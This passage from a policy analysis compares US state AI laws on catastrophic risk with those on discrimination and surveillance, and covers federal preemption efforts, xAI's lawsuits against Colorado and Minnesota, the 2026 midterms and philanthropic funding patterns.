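| State law | Main concern | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Starts in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
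| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination at work | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Fake intimate images | In force since August 2026; under appeal |

Illinois has both kinds of law. AI Law Tracker, an online guide, lists the state's employment law as an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. But Illinois adopted that law before it turned to frontier safety, so we can't tell from its example whether a catastrophe law makes a later rights law harder to pass. A better test would compare states that debated frontier bills with similar states that did not, and count how many surveillance and discrimination bills passed in each group over the next few years.

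One framing may be more likely to displace the other inside a single body with a fixed staff and one list of priorities. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's remit when it turned the institute towards security, and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice moved discrimination off their mandatory list. A legislature, by contrast, can pass several AI bills in a session, as Colorado did in 2026, when it also approved rules on chatbots for children and AI in therapy. However, it is not clear that concern about catastrophe caused either the British or the European change. Industry pressure, a preference for relying on other laws and the government's own politics could each have had the same effect.

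### The federal administration against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* responds that the act required companies to guard against discrimination and did not expressly require any ideological bias.

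Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the act on 9 April 2026, and the federal government asked to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending. The lawsuit may have made the compromise more urgent, but it can't have prompted it, because the working group had agreed on the text in March.

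The replacement is not yet safe either. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's case could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October, when the attorney general was preparing a hearing on detailed rules. By then, technology companies and banks were asking him to revise the rules, partly because they had so little time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

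The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed treating AI companies as deceptive if they distort a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal also addresses state laws that might require such changes. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law, and that the FTC has no authority to override one.

The administration also backed xAI against Minnesota, which bans AI tools that add realistic nudity to photographs and sets a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds days before the ban took effect (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September, a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown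 irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. The judge's reasons have little bearing on whether the ban is constitutional.

In both cases federal lawyers attacked a rights law. A law against helping terrorists make pathogens is harder to describe as ideological, which may give catastrophe framing a political advantage under this administration, though not a reliable one. The executive order also called for a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws, which could include frontier safety laws. Trump said in early November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but told foreign leaders two weeks later that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. State legislators have carried on regardless. By June they were increasingly doing what he had warned them not to do, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI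 regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were also the two strongest themes in the message test a year earlier. Neither bioweapons nor police surveillance was prominent among the campaign issues WilmerHale lists, so the two framings may lose less attention to each other than to issues that affect voters at home and at work.

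That could also make them allies. Parents who want chatbots tested before release have a reason to support independent audits, and a law on audits could also cover dangerous capabilities and discrimination. But legislators could just as easily pass only an age limit for chatbots. In Colorado, some parents whose children had died by suicide after long use of chatbots told legislators that the state's chatbot bill did not go far enough.

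Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. Those results are weak evidence of public support for catastrophe framing, because a candidate backed by a safety group may win for reasons unrelated to AI. Strong federal legislation now looks more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The administration's record suggests that Trump would be more likely to sign a bill about weapons than one about discrimination.

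### Does money for one come out of the other?

Grants to well-known critics of AI's present harms show no obvious loss of funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, the research group that criticised the 2023 pause letter, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction. Its yearly support rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work mostly on AI's present effects.

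These figures make a sudden collapse in funding for rights work unlikely. But they cover only a few recipients, and foundations may have planned the 2023 grants before extinction became a popular topic. ChatGPT's release also drew money to nearly every AI cause. Without the warnings about extinction, rights groups might have received less because fewer donors would have thought about AI, or more because they would have had fewer competitors.

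The answer also depends on whether displacement means that rights groups get less money or a smaller share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors give $10 million a year to each cause, then raise rights funding to $15 million and catastrophe funding to $45 million. Rights groups now have 50% more money, but their share has fallen from half to a quarter. They can hire more staff and still be outnumbered at hearings. Researchers would also have to decide how to count money that fits neither category, such as grants to make society more resilient to AI in general.

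The existing data do not settle the question. To settle it, researchers would need several years of grants classified by purpose, including company and government money, and some evidence of what donors would otherwise have funded. Records of rejected applications would help with the latter, but foundations seldom publish them.
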